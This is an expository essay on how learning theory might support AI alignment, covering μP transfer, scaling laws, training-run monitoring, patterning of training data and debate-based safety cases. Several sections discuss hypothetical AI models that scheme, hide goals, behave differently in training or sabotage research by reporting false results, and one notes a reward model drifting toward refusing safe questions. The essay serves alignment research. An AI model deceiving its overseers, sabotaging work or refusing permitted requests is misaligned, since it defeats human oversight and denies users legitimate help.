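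In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained four-layer GPT-3-style transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768, scaling the training settings with width. Wider models matched or beat narrower ones throughout training, except for a brief period early on. However, they used only one random seed and compared only the loss.

Theorists can also choose between several infinite networks as approximations. Very wide networks can be lazy or rich, depending on how their outputs scale with width. In residual networks, where each layer adds its output to a running total, theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. Simon and colleagues report that transformers in these two limits reach qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which limit matters more. If the dataset stays fixed while the number of parameters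 goes to infinity, the model can fit the data perfectly, so this limit can't reproduce the way loss falls with model size. To study that, theorists have to let the model and the dataset grow together.

### Carrying training settings to wider models

The clearest practical success is with hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. Engineers can find good values for a small model by trial and error, but doing the same for a large model takes too much compute. Values copied from the small model often fail in the large one. When Yang and colleagues widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten.

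The maximal update parameterisation (μP) adjusts the learning rate to a network's width by working out how small weight changes add up. A hidden neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and sums the results. Suppose every input has size 1 and one training step changes every weight by 0.0001. If all the changes push the sum in the same direction, it changes by 0.026 at a width of 256 and by 0.41 at a width of 4,096. If the changes are unrelated to the inputs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by 0.0016 and 0.0064 at those widths. μP assumes the first case, because the updates come from the same kind of data that the neuron will receive next. A network 16 times wider therefore needs a learning rate 16 times smaller in its hidden layers.

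The initial weights are random, so their contributions cancel, and a variance proportional to $1/n$ keeps the hidden sums at a steady size. But μP makes the initial output weights smaller still, on the assumption that changes in the last hidden layer line up with them. The table shows how each setting changes when the width grows 16-fold with the Adam optimiser.

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
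|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | divided by 16 | divided by 16 | unchanged | divided by 16 |
| Output | divided by 16 | divided by 256 | unchanged | divided by 16 |

Yang and colleagues tested μP on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, using settings they had tuned on a model with 13 million. The test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe. When they copied the settings without μP, training diverged. Tuning the settings took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

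They then tuned a model with 40 million weights and carried its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The validation loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they retrained the model with its original settings. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because the retrained model also used a different form of attention, by mistake, and lower numerical precision. The BERT result is therefore better evidence for the method, although the GPT-3 result does show that the transferred settings work at that size.

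Yang and colleagues report that the method does not transfer settings that control regularisation, such as dropout and weight decay. In their language experiments, the small model needed a width of at least about 256 and 5,000 or more training steps. They also found that the best size for the initial weights did not transfer well across depth.

They also find it puzzling that the best learning rate settles at a width where the network's function is still changing. The function must still be changing, because if the small model behaved just like the large one, there would be no reason to train the large one. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly with width and largely determine the best settings, which may partly explain this. For alignment, the success of hyperparameter transfer gives no reason to expect a small model's behaviour to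 carry over to a large one, since transfer is useful only because the two behave differently.

### Did the theory explain the success?

The reasoning behind μP depends on alignment, which here means how far a layer's weights, or the updates to them, point in the same direction as its inputs. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured alignment throughout training in transformers of three sizes, as part of a larger study of tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion weights. On their scale, 0.5 means a layer's weights and inputs are unrelated, and 1 means they are fully aligned. In models with 1.9 billion weights trained with Adam, the values changed a great deal during training and never exceeded 0.8 in the ordinary hidden layers. For the neuron in the example above, a value of 0.75 would mean dividing the learning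 rate by 8 instead of 16.

Everett and colleagues also found that all four schemes they tried, not just μP, could allow transfer once each layer had its own rule for the learning rate. The best combination for Adam used the standard initial variances with the learning rates in the last column of the table. The extra shrinking of the output weights, which is central to the theory of μP, was therefore unnecessary in these experiments.

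Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, offer a different explanation of why learning rates transfer. They measured how much each update changed a layer's output, as a fraction of that output. This fraction equals the relative change in the weights multiplied by an alignment ratio, which compares how well the update and the existing weights line up with the inputs. μP relies on the assumption that this ratio grows as the square root of the width. In LLaMA-style language models, the assumption held only briefly before the ratio fell to about 1 at every width.

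One reason is that each batch contained over a million tokens, while the layers had at most 6,144 inputs. An update averages over the whole batch, so its effect on any one token comes mostly from the other tokens, and μP's argument no longer applies.

After this early period, wide and narrow networks need the same relative change in their weights per step, whereas μP prescribes a smaller change for wider networks. Weight decay can keep the change equal if its strength rises as the learning rate falls. Each step, decay shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth from the updates, and the relative change per step is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.004, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the width grows 16-fold, μP cuts $\eta$ to 0.00025. If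 $\lambda$ stays at 0.1, the relative change falls to a quarter of what it was, as μP prescribes. If $\lambda$ rises to 1.6, the relative change stays the same because $\eta\lambda$ does. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well when $\lambda$ was raised in this way and poorly when it was held fixed.

They conclude that μP mostly helps at the start of training, when its smaller learning rate acts as an extra warm-up. They could sometimes get the same benefit by dropping μP and raising the learning rate gradually along an exponential curve, although this needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. (Everett and colleagues' main experiments had no weight decay. Kosson and colleagues suggest that learning rates partly transfer in that case because the weights keep growing in proportion to the learning rate, which also makes the relative changes similar across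 widths.)

The most successful extrapolation in the field rests on an assumption that fails for most of a typical language-model training run. Engineers can tolerate this because they can check the loss. It is more worrying for a safety forecast, because the original theory gave no reason to expect that the choice between two versions of weight decay would decide whether the transfer worked. Everett and colleagues add that when two layers need different rules, the mismatch may appear only above a certain model size.

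### Fitting a scaling law and deriving one

Scaling laws extrapolate the loss itself. For a dataset of $P$ tokens and a model large enough not to be the bottleneck, the usual form is

$$L(P)=L_\infty+B\,P^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of data removes. Similar laws hold for model size and compute.

To fit the law, we train a few models and solve for the constants. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with 10 million tokens, 2.5 with 100 million and 2.2 with a billion. The second drop is 0.6 times the first, which gives $\alpha\approx0.22$ and $L_\infty=1.75$. The formula then predicts a loss of 2.02 with 10 billion tokens, and training a model on that much data would test the law. Deriving the law is harder, because we have to calculate $\alpha$ without using the curve we want to predict.

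*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives a power law from the idea that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, called quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises the model's assumptions: networks learn discrete skills that reduce the loss, they learn the most useful ones first, and how often each skill is needed in the data falls as a power law.

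Let the $k$-th most common skill have a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and suppose that each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed. A network that has learned the first $K$ skills still pays for the rest, so its excess loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>K}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\approx\frac{K^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of weights, the excess loss falls as a power of model size, with exponent $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. A network with the 10 most common skills lacks the required skill in 5.8% of cases, and one with the 100 most common lacks it in 0.6%, so a model ten times larger has about a tenth of the excess loss.

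The exponent for data is different. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, the rarest skill it can learn from $P$ tokens has a frequency proportional to $1/P$. So $K$ grows as $P^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the excess loss falls with exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. With $\alpha=1$ the exponent is 1/2, so cutting the excess loss to a tenth takes 100 times as much data.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They also used a language model's gradients to sort its behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow a power law that matches the measured exponent. But their theory assumes that frequencies follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives such a distribution from more basic premises, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel instead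 of one by one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

Several different explanations lead to a power law, so finding one in the loss is weak evidence for any of them. For example, *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* derives one from an exponential distribution of the barriers that a network has to cross in training, without assuming any power law in the data. Simon and colleagues regard predicting the exponents as the decisive test.

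### Exponents from the statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) attempted that test in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They propose that more data lets a model use words further back in the text.

The analysis starts from two properties of a text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, described by $n^{-\beta}$. The other is how the uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With $n$ earlier tokens visible, the uncertainty exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$.

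A model trained on $P$ tokens can only estimate correlations with a random error of about $P^{-1/2}$. It can therefore use tokens at distance $n$ only when $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than this error, which limits it to a horizon of

$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model quickly learns to use everything within the horizon, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains there, $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$. This gives

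$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, $\gamma$ is 0.325 and $\beta$ is 0.88. Ten times as much data should therefore make the horizon 3.7 times as long and reduce the excess loss to 65% of its previous value.

| Dataset | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
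| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues compared these predictions with the loss curves of transformers trained from scratch. For each amount of data, they took the lowest loss across context lengths, then fitted an exponent to the first few points of the resulting curve. On WikiText, the 95% confidence interval of the fit overlapped the predicted range even when they included all eight points. On TinyStories, the two overlapped until they had included about ten of the first twelve points. They also measured the loss separately for each context length and rescaled the resulting curves using $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The rescaled curves roughly coincided, as the theory predicts.

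Cagnetta and colleagues have come closer than anyone else to deriving a scaling exponent for real text. They adjusted no constant to match the final curves, but their prediction isn't fully independent of those curves, because they estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of their own trained models, using the model trained on the most data. They couldn't measure the uncertainty after long stretches of text by counting, since there are too many possible contexts. Different architectures gave consistent values, which supports their claim that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. On WikiText, the correlations followed one power law at short distances and another at longer ones, and they used the short-distance law because the horizon lay in that range.

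The experiments also tested horizons of a few tens of tokens at most, whereas frontier models use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more and train on trillions. A small uncertainty in the exponent matters when extrapolating that far. With 1,000 times as much data, under the WikiText prediction, the excess loss could fall to anywhere between 32% and 45% of its starting value. The theory also doesn't predict $B$ or $L_\infty$, so it can't be used to calculate a particular model's loss. And it doesn't cover every architecture, since Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to learn too slowly within the horizon.

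### Do different models learn the same representations?

Small experiments would also be easier to trust if all networks ended up with much the same internals. Simon and colleagues collect considerable evidence that they do. Networks with different initial weights, widths and architectures often develop similar representations, and so do networks trained on different collections of photographs. As language models get better at predicting text, their representations also become more similar to those of vision models. A convolutional network and a transformer trained to generate images have produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

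The pictures are the strongest part of this evidence because anyone can compare two of them directly. Researchers comparing representations have to choose a measure of similarity, and Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gröger and colleagues that the apparent convergence depends crucially on this choice.

Two models can agree on every word's nearest neighbour and still arrange the words differently. Suppose one model places six words along a line, with cat and dog at 0 and 1, car and bus at 10 and 11, and rose and tulip at 50 and 51. A second model swaps the vehicles and the flowers. Each word keeps its nearest neighbour, so a measure based on nearest neighbours gives perfect agreement. A measure based on all the distances gives lower agreement, because the animals are closer to the vehicles in the first model and closer to the flowers in the second.

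A developer who wants to apply a finding from one model to another therefore needs to know which kind of similarity the finding depends on. For instance, a probe that looks for a direction representing dishonesty might not work on a second model just because both models represent the same inputs as similar. The experiments on subliminal learning are another reason for caution, since traits passed much more readily between copies of one model than between models with separate training histories.

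### Abilities and dispositions

The loss is an average over everything a model predicts, so it can follow a smooth, predictable curve even when particular abilities appear suddenly. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it cuts the loss on that token from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.000004, too little to notice on a scaling curve. Michaud and colleagues propose that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many such drops.

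An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because it depends on several steps. If a task has 20 independent steps, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who had measured the individual steps could have predicted this, but only by knowing in advance what the steps were.

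Dispositions are harder to predict than abilities, because lower loss does not necessarily favour one disposition over another. AISI asks how much a model's behaviour in new situations depends on its random initial weights. If it depends heavily on them, a developer would have to predict how often each disposition arises at a given model size, and a single small training run would be a poor guide. AISI also asks whether simple scaling laws could predict the size at which signs of a concealed goal increase sharply, and knows of no prior work on this. A small model may not be able to recognise that it is in training, in which case finding no deception in small models would be very weak evidence about large ones.

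### When the model produces its own data

Most of the theory also assumes that the data stay fixed while the model learns. Developers now train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model's behaviour determines which examples it sees next.

This can greatly change how long learning takes. Suppose a model chooses between two actions, takes the better one with probability $p$, and has a single adjustable number, the log-odds $z$ of that action. If we show it the right answer every time, gradient flow on the usual cross-entropy loss gives

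$$\frac{dz}{dt}=1-p$$

If the model gets a reward of 1 for the better action and 0 for the other, following the gradient of its expected reward gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p\,(1-p)$$

The extra factor of $p$ appears because the model earns the reward only when it tries the better action.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 50%, shown the answer | Time to reach 50%, rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 |
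| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 |

Suppose a developer stops reinforcement learning at time 500. Small models that start out taking the better action 0.1% of the time or less have learned almost nothing by then. A larger model that starts at 1% takes it half the time by time 108 and nearly always by time 500. The developer would have no trend among the small models to extrapolate. If the action is rare in the pretraining text, the pretraining loss would not help predict this either. The same arithmetic applies if the rewarded action is a way of cheating on the task.

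Real reinforcement learning is more complicated, because it involves long sequences of actions and developers may revise the rewards. The theorem linking regret to stages of training is a first step towards a theory of it. But a derivation like Cagnetta and colleagues' doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on correlations in a fixed body of text becoming clearer as the sample grows. AISI says it also knows of no prior work on extending such theories to cases where a model and its data change together.

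## Using tested predictions in alignment work

A developer can avoid some of the difficulty of extrapolating from small models by applying theory to the large model itself, during training or soon afterwards. The theory can then be useful without giving a full forecast, as long as it identifies what to measure, which data to change or which assumption to check.

### Monitoring a training run

To monitor a training run, a developer first chooses a statistic that theory connects to a change of solution, such as the local learning coefficient (LLC). The developer measures it throughout earlier, harmless runs to learn how much it normally varies, then sets an alarm threshold. Before the new run starts, the developer also decides how to respond to an alarm, for example by saving the checkpoint, pausing the run and testing the model for a fixed list of dangerous abilities. Deciding this early is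 better because people who want a run to continue can usually find a harmless explanation for an alarm.

Thresholds are hard to set when a developer monitors many statistics. Suppose a developer tracks 144 parts of a model at 154 checkpoints and inspects any change larger than three standard deviations of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, 0.27% of changes exceed that threshold by chance, which gives about 60 false alarms in a run where nothing happens. A threshold of five standard deviations would almost eliminate false alarms but would miss smaller real changes.

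Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, at its 154 public checkpoints. The model's task was to predict which closing bracket comes next in a string of nested brackets. They first found the 26 components (out of 144) that account for most of the model's performance on this task, using only interventions, such as removing a component's output and recording how the predictions change. Then they measured the shape of the loss around every component's weights and compared the two sets of results.

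One of their measures, the Fisher trace, summarises how quickly the model's predictions change as a component's weights are perturbed. Changes in the Fisher trace between checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's causal effect, which is how much removing the component alters the predictions. Most of this correlation came from a trend common to the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the typical one across the model, the correlation was still 0.50. A developer could therefore use the Fisher trace to notice that something in the model was changing, but it would be a poor guide to which components were changing.

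Another measure, closer to the LLC, counts the directions in which a component's weights are tightly constrained. Its changes had a correlation of 0.47 with causal changes in components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 in the circuit itself. A circuit component gains influence mostly by growing along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't increase the count. Someone monitoring this count could therefore easily have missed the growth of the mechanism they were looking for. The best measure, with a correlation of 0.97, records the effect of scaling a component's output slightly up or down. This is almost a small version of removing the component, and it doesn't require singular learning theory (SLT).

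The study also raises doubts about the usual way of estimating the LLC. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples within the region where predictions stay the same, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03% of it. At least for this task, measuring curvature directly would have worked as well.

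All of this comes from one model and one artificial task. The correlation between geometry and causal effect at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. Pythia-1B also learned bracket matching gradually and incompletely, so there was no sudden change to test an alarm on. Ji and colleagues analysed finished checkpoints without fixing an alarm rule in advance, so we can't tell from their results how many real changes such a rule would catch.

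### Measuring how a component responds to data

A developer who changes the training data wants to know what each change will do inside the model. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this with susceptibilities, which are the responses of model components to small changes in the data distribution.

Suppose we mix a small fraction $h$ of new data $q'$ into the training distribution $q$, which gives $q_h=(1-h)q+hq'$. Let $\phi_C(w)$ be the increase in loss when we change the weights of component $C$ and leave the others alone. The susceptibility is

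$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \Delta L\big]$$

The angle brackets denote an average over weights near the trained ones, sampled as for the LLC, and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The covariance on the right makes the method practical because estimating it requires only samples around the existing model, without retraining on $q_h$.

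For example, suppose there are two equally likely samples. In one, $\phi_C$ is 0.1 and $\Delta L$ is 0.2. In the other, $\phi_C$ is 0.3 and $\Delta L$ is 0.6. The covariance is 0.02, so $\chi=-0.02$. With $n\beta=30$ and 1% of new data, the formula predicts that the average of $\phi_C$ will fall by $30\times0.02\times0.01=0.006$, from 0.200 to 0.194. We can check this by reweighting each sample by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$, which gives 0.1940. Unlike the classical influence function, this formula doesn't require inverting the curvature.

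Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million weights, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and looked for the main patterns in the results. The strongest pattern, which accounted for over 95% of the variation, separated the starts of words from their ends. The second separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues phrases seen earlier in the text, from the other heads. It accounted for less than 2% of the variation but appeared in all four training runs they examined.

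Researchers already knew about this circuit, so finding it is a good test of the method but not a discovery. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the work to 780,000 susceptibility vectors from a 14-million-weight Pythia model, which formed clusters for hundreds of patterns in English, mathematics and code. Wang and Murfet (2026) report in *Patterning* that about half of the clusters matched features that a different interpretability method had found in a larger Pythia model. The agreement suggests that both methods detect something real, although it does not explain the other half of the clusters.

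### From measuring structure to shaping it

Wang and Murfet run the calculation backwards. If $d\mu$ is the change in the measured quantities and $dh$ the change in the data, then to first order $d\mu=\chi\,dh$. The smallest change in the data that produces a desired effect is

$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the susceptibility matrix. For one quantity and three groups of data with susceptibilities 2, 1 and 0, raising the quantity by 0.5 takes changes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the weights of the three groups. They call this method patterning. In practice it has five steps.

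1. Choose the quantities to change, and the direction of each change.
2. Train a model on the original data and estimate how each quantity responds to each training example.
3. Invert the matrix to get a new weight for every example.
4. Train a new model on the reweighted data.
5. Check the intended effect, then look for unintended ones.

In their simplest experiment, Wang and Murfet used this to control the induction circuit. Giving zero weight to the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit almost completely prevented it from forming. Quadrupling their weight made it form earlier, and these models often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The prediction was correct, but someone who knew what the circuit does could probably have guessed that removing repeated phrases would weaken it. Estimating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much compute as training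 the model.

Their other experiment is directly relevant to underspecification. Small transformers were trained to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested, using data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule checks the nesting, and the other checks only whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The training data left out strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((". Networks trained on the original data usually learned the counting rule, and their average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%.

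In the most encouraging result on data selection so far, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to identify strings that would be correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. According to the theory, adding more of these strings should make the nesting rule more complex and therefore less likely. All 100 networks trained on the modified data learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.4%. Adding a different set of strings, chosen to favour the nesting rule, raised this accuracy to 50%. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the added data changed how the networks generalised without including any examples of the behaviour in question.

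It also has two weaknesses. The strings that favoured nesting were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for nesting. The predicted outcome therefore occurred through a different mechanism from the one the theory gave, perhaps because the change in data was too large for a linear approximation. The second weakness matters more for alignment. To find the useful strings, Wang and Murfet needed networks that had already learned each rule, and they identified these networks by testing them on the omitted strings. A developer worried about deceptive alignment does not have a verified honest model and a verified deceptive one to compare, or a test that tells them apart.

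### Patterning at nine billion weights

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers, even wrong ones. This one was based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs of answers. The researchers measured its losses on parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. In the Easy part the right answer has the fancier style, in the Hard part the wrong one does, and in the Normal part the styles match.

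They set a target that raised the Easy loss and lowered the Hard loss, so that the model would rely less on style. They also tried a finer target that treated five subject areas separately. The table gives percentage accuracies, averaged over five training runs.

| Test | Original data | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
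| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The three-part target largely worked as intended, and a simpler reweighting based only on length did much worse. The same weights also reduced the bias in smaller and larger Gemma models without being recalculated, and partly reduced it in a Llama model. However, the gains were very uneven, as hard accuracy rose by 36 percentage points on chat but barely rose on code.

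The method also lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on safe questions that the model should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, since a model that learns to distrust length may start to prefer refusals. They traced most of the drop to a small class of such pairs and confirmed this with an ablation. The method makes this kind of tracing possible because each weight belongs to a particular example that someone can read.

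The evidence for the size of the improvement is weaker. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. They also tried several targets and strengths before selecting one. A competing method that suppresses formatting features inside a different reward model gained 13.2 points on the Hard part of RM-Bench, compared with 14.2 for their method, and needed no retraining.

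Patterning is harder to apply to a model's goals than to its style, because it needs a measurable quantity to target. Developers have a benchmark for a preference for long answers, but no benchmark that reliably detects a concealed goal. Wang and Murfet suggest requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. That might work if someone can list the patterns, but a model also has to respond to deception to be able to warn a user about a scam. Wang and Murfet describe these alignment applications as prospective.

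### When interpretability's assumptions should hold

Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in its internal activations, and that only a few features are active at a time. Learning theory could help them predict when these assumptions should be true. A researcher would write down a model of the data, derive how a network trained on such data represents each feature, and work out the conditions under which a given interpretability tool should recover those features. The researcher would then test the tool on artificial data with known features, both when those conditions are met and when they are not.

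The small autoencoder that Chen and colleagues used to test SLT gives an example of such a condition. In its hexagon solution, the arrows for the six features are 60 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, it can be identified from the network's internal state. But the arrows at 0 and 120 degrees add up exactly to the arrow at 60 degrees, so the internal state is the same when those two features are active together as when only the one between them is active. No tool that uses only this state can tell the two cases apart.

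How much this matters depends on how sparse the features are. If each is independently active 1% of the time, about 2.5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with about 66% if each is active 30% of the time. A tool that assumes sparsity would therefore usually work in the first case and often fail in the second. Karkada and colleagues' word2vec theory is a comparable result for linear features in real text, because it derives the directions from word counts before training.

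Most of this work remains to be done for large models. PrincInt points out that many interpretability methods assume a hypothesis about representations, but that few come from a theory of data or learning, or have been tested against one. Its PIRAMID division plans to build artificial datasets with a known hierarchy of features, which should resemble natural data closely enough to be a fair test. It aims to turn these into a public benchmark within a year. The hard part will be showing that a tool that passes on artificial data also works on a language model, where nobody knows the true features. PrincInt regards fully reverse-engineering an AI system as neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment that scales.

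### Premises for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Theory can help when the argument depends on a premise that ordinary testing can't establish. The developer would break the argument into claims and look for a theorem to support each claim that tests don't settle. They would then check whether each theorem's assumptions hold in the actual training run, and work out how much harm could follow if one were false.

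*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate to make it honest. The safety case has four main claims: the system has become good at the debate game, being good at the game implies being mostly honest, the system stays honest during deployment, and the setting tolerates some errors. The first claim holds only if training has converged sufficiently, and learning theory would help determine whether it has.

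These claims can be combined in a calculation. Suppose each dishonest answer lowers the system's expected debate score by at least 0.2, and training has brought its average score to within 0.01 of the best possible. Then at most 5% of its answers are dishonest. If sabotaging a project takes dishonesty in at least half of the answers, the chance of sabotage is at most 10%, even if the dishonest answers come in clusters. To lower that limit to 1%, a company would have to reduce the gap in score to 0.001. If the gap is inversely proportional to the square root of training time, that takes 100 times as much training.

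Nobody can observe the gap, because nobody knows the best possible score. A flat training curve does not show that training has converged. Deep linear networks pause on plateaus before learning weaker patterns, and a model that learns from reward can go a long time without improving if it rarely tries the better action. A theorem about convergence would have to rule out such plateaus. It would also have to cover a system that deliberately avoids certain actions, which is why Buhl and colleagues' argument also relies on guarantees about exploration.

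In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Requiring them would make theory more valuable, because a case for continuing a run is partly about a model that doesn't exist yet. Tests of the current checkpoint can support claims about that checkpoint, but the case also needs some reason to expect that further training won't produce a dangerous change. Existing theories can forecast changes only in networks simple enough that researchers can list in advance what they could learn. For now, a safety case would have to rely mainly on frequent testing and on limits to what the model can do during training. Mechanistic estimates of rare outputs might eventually provide further support, but they don't yet work on trained networks of any useful size.

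### Could experiments do the same job?

Some alignment researchers doubt that this work justifies the effort. One sceptic of SLT could not think of an application that seemed both plausible and considerably useful. The sceptic also objected that ordinary tests could have answered all the questions that the published experiments answered. For example, a researcher can find out when a small transformer learns to continue repeated phrases by testing it at regular intervals during training.

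A defender replied that this judges the experiments by the wrong standard, because researchers have to try a new instrument first on cases where they can check the answer. Once experiments have confirmed a theory, people can use it to draw conclusions about untested cases, whereas an isolated experiment supports few conclusions about other cases. The defender also pointed to a 2023 prediction, made from the free energy formula, that training would include stages in which the loss hardly changes while the LLC falls. Researchers later saw such stages in small transformers, and it isn't obvious which other statistic would have led them to look for them.

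The sceptic accepted that the theory makes some correct predictions but fairly objected that this does not make it useful. The sceptic proposed testing whether the theory notably improves predictions of how models behave after training, even in a limited set of cases. The parentheses experiment seems to pass this test, since it used susceptibilities to identify which harmless-looking examples would change the networks' behaviour on strings that were not in their training data. However, it passes only for a toy problem, and it took a lot of resources. The reward-model result is more practical, but a method without this theory did about as well. So far, theory has not clearly done better than a determined program of experiments on any problem where both could be tried.

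The two sides come closest to agreeing about problems that experiments can't reach. Theory has its best argument there, although it also has the least evidence. The sceptic's example is a model that is actively scheming. Researchers don't have the internals of such a model to practise on, and a method that works on an imitation may fail on a real one. They could use internal properties against a scheming model only if those properties were established well enough to rely on without that practice, which the sceptic grants would take fundamental scientific advances.

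### Time, capabilities and automated research

Even researchers who accept that argument may think the work will come too late. Resolution says that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models. The history of patterning is mildly encouraging, since it went from a model with 3 million weights in January 2026 to one with 9 billion in September. Theory can also be useful before it is complete, for instance by improving the choice of fine-tuning data. But extending patterning from style to goals is a different kind of step from applying it to a larger model, and there is no comparable record of progress on it.

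Another serious objection is that a better theory of learning will mostly help developers build more capable systems. Scaling rules such as μP have already reduced the compute needed to tune large models, and a method that speeds up the formation of one circuit could speed up others. The best reply is that developers can improve capabilities by trial and error, because they can test whether a model got better at programming, for example. Trial and error works badly for behaviour that no test reveals, so theory should help alignment more than capabilities. This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference, and the argument applies better to work on concealed goals than to work on training speed. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after a review for possible misuse.

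AI systems may well do much of the theory soon, but human theorists aren't wasting their time, because someone still has to decide whether to trust the results. A program can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem's definition of deception captures what we are afraid of. The earlier attempts to write down such a definition show how easily it can go wrong.

Resolution treats automation as a reason to work on theory. Combining proofs with experiments gives two different filters for bad ideas. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. If experiments pass 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, about 14% of the ideas that pass are good. If a theoretical check then passes 80% of the remaining good ideas and 10% of the remaining bad ones, the share rises to about 56%. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but a model that writes both the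 proof and the experiment could make the same mistake in each. Resolution says current models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove. It is also not confident that automation will work in time, even if the models involved are not scheming.

### Raising confidence without a guarantee

Resolution takes a position between hoping for a proof of safety and relying on experiments alone. It aims to prove that, under stated assumptions about the training process, certain training methods, such as debate, become safe as training time and data grow. It does not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks. Researchers would then use experiments to bring real training as close to the assumptions as possible, though the assumptions may never hold exactly.

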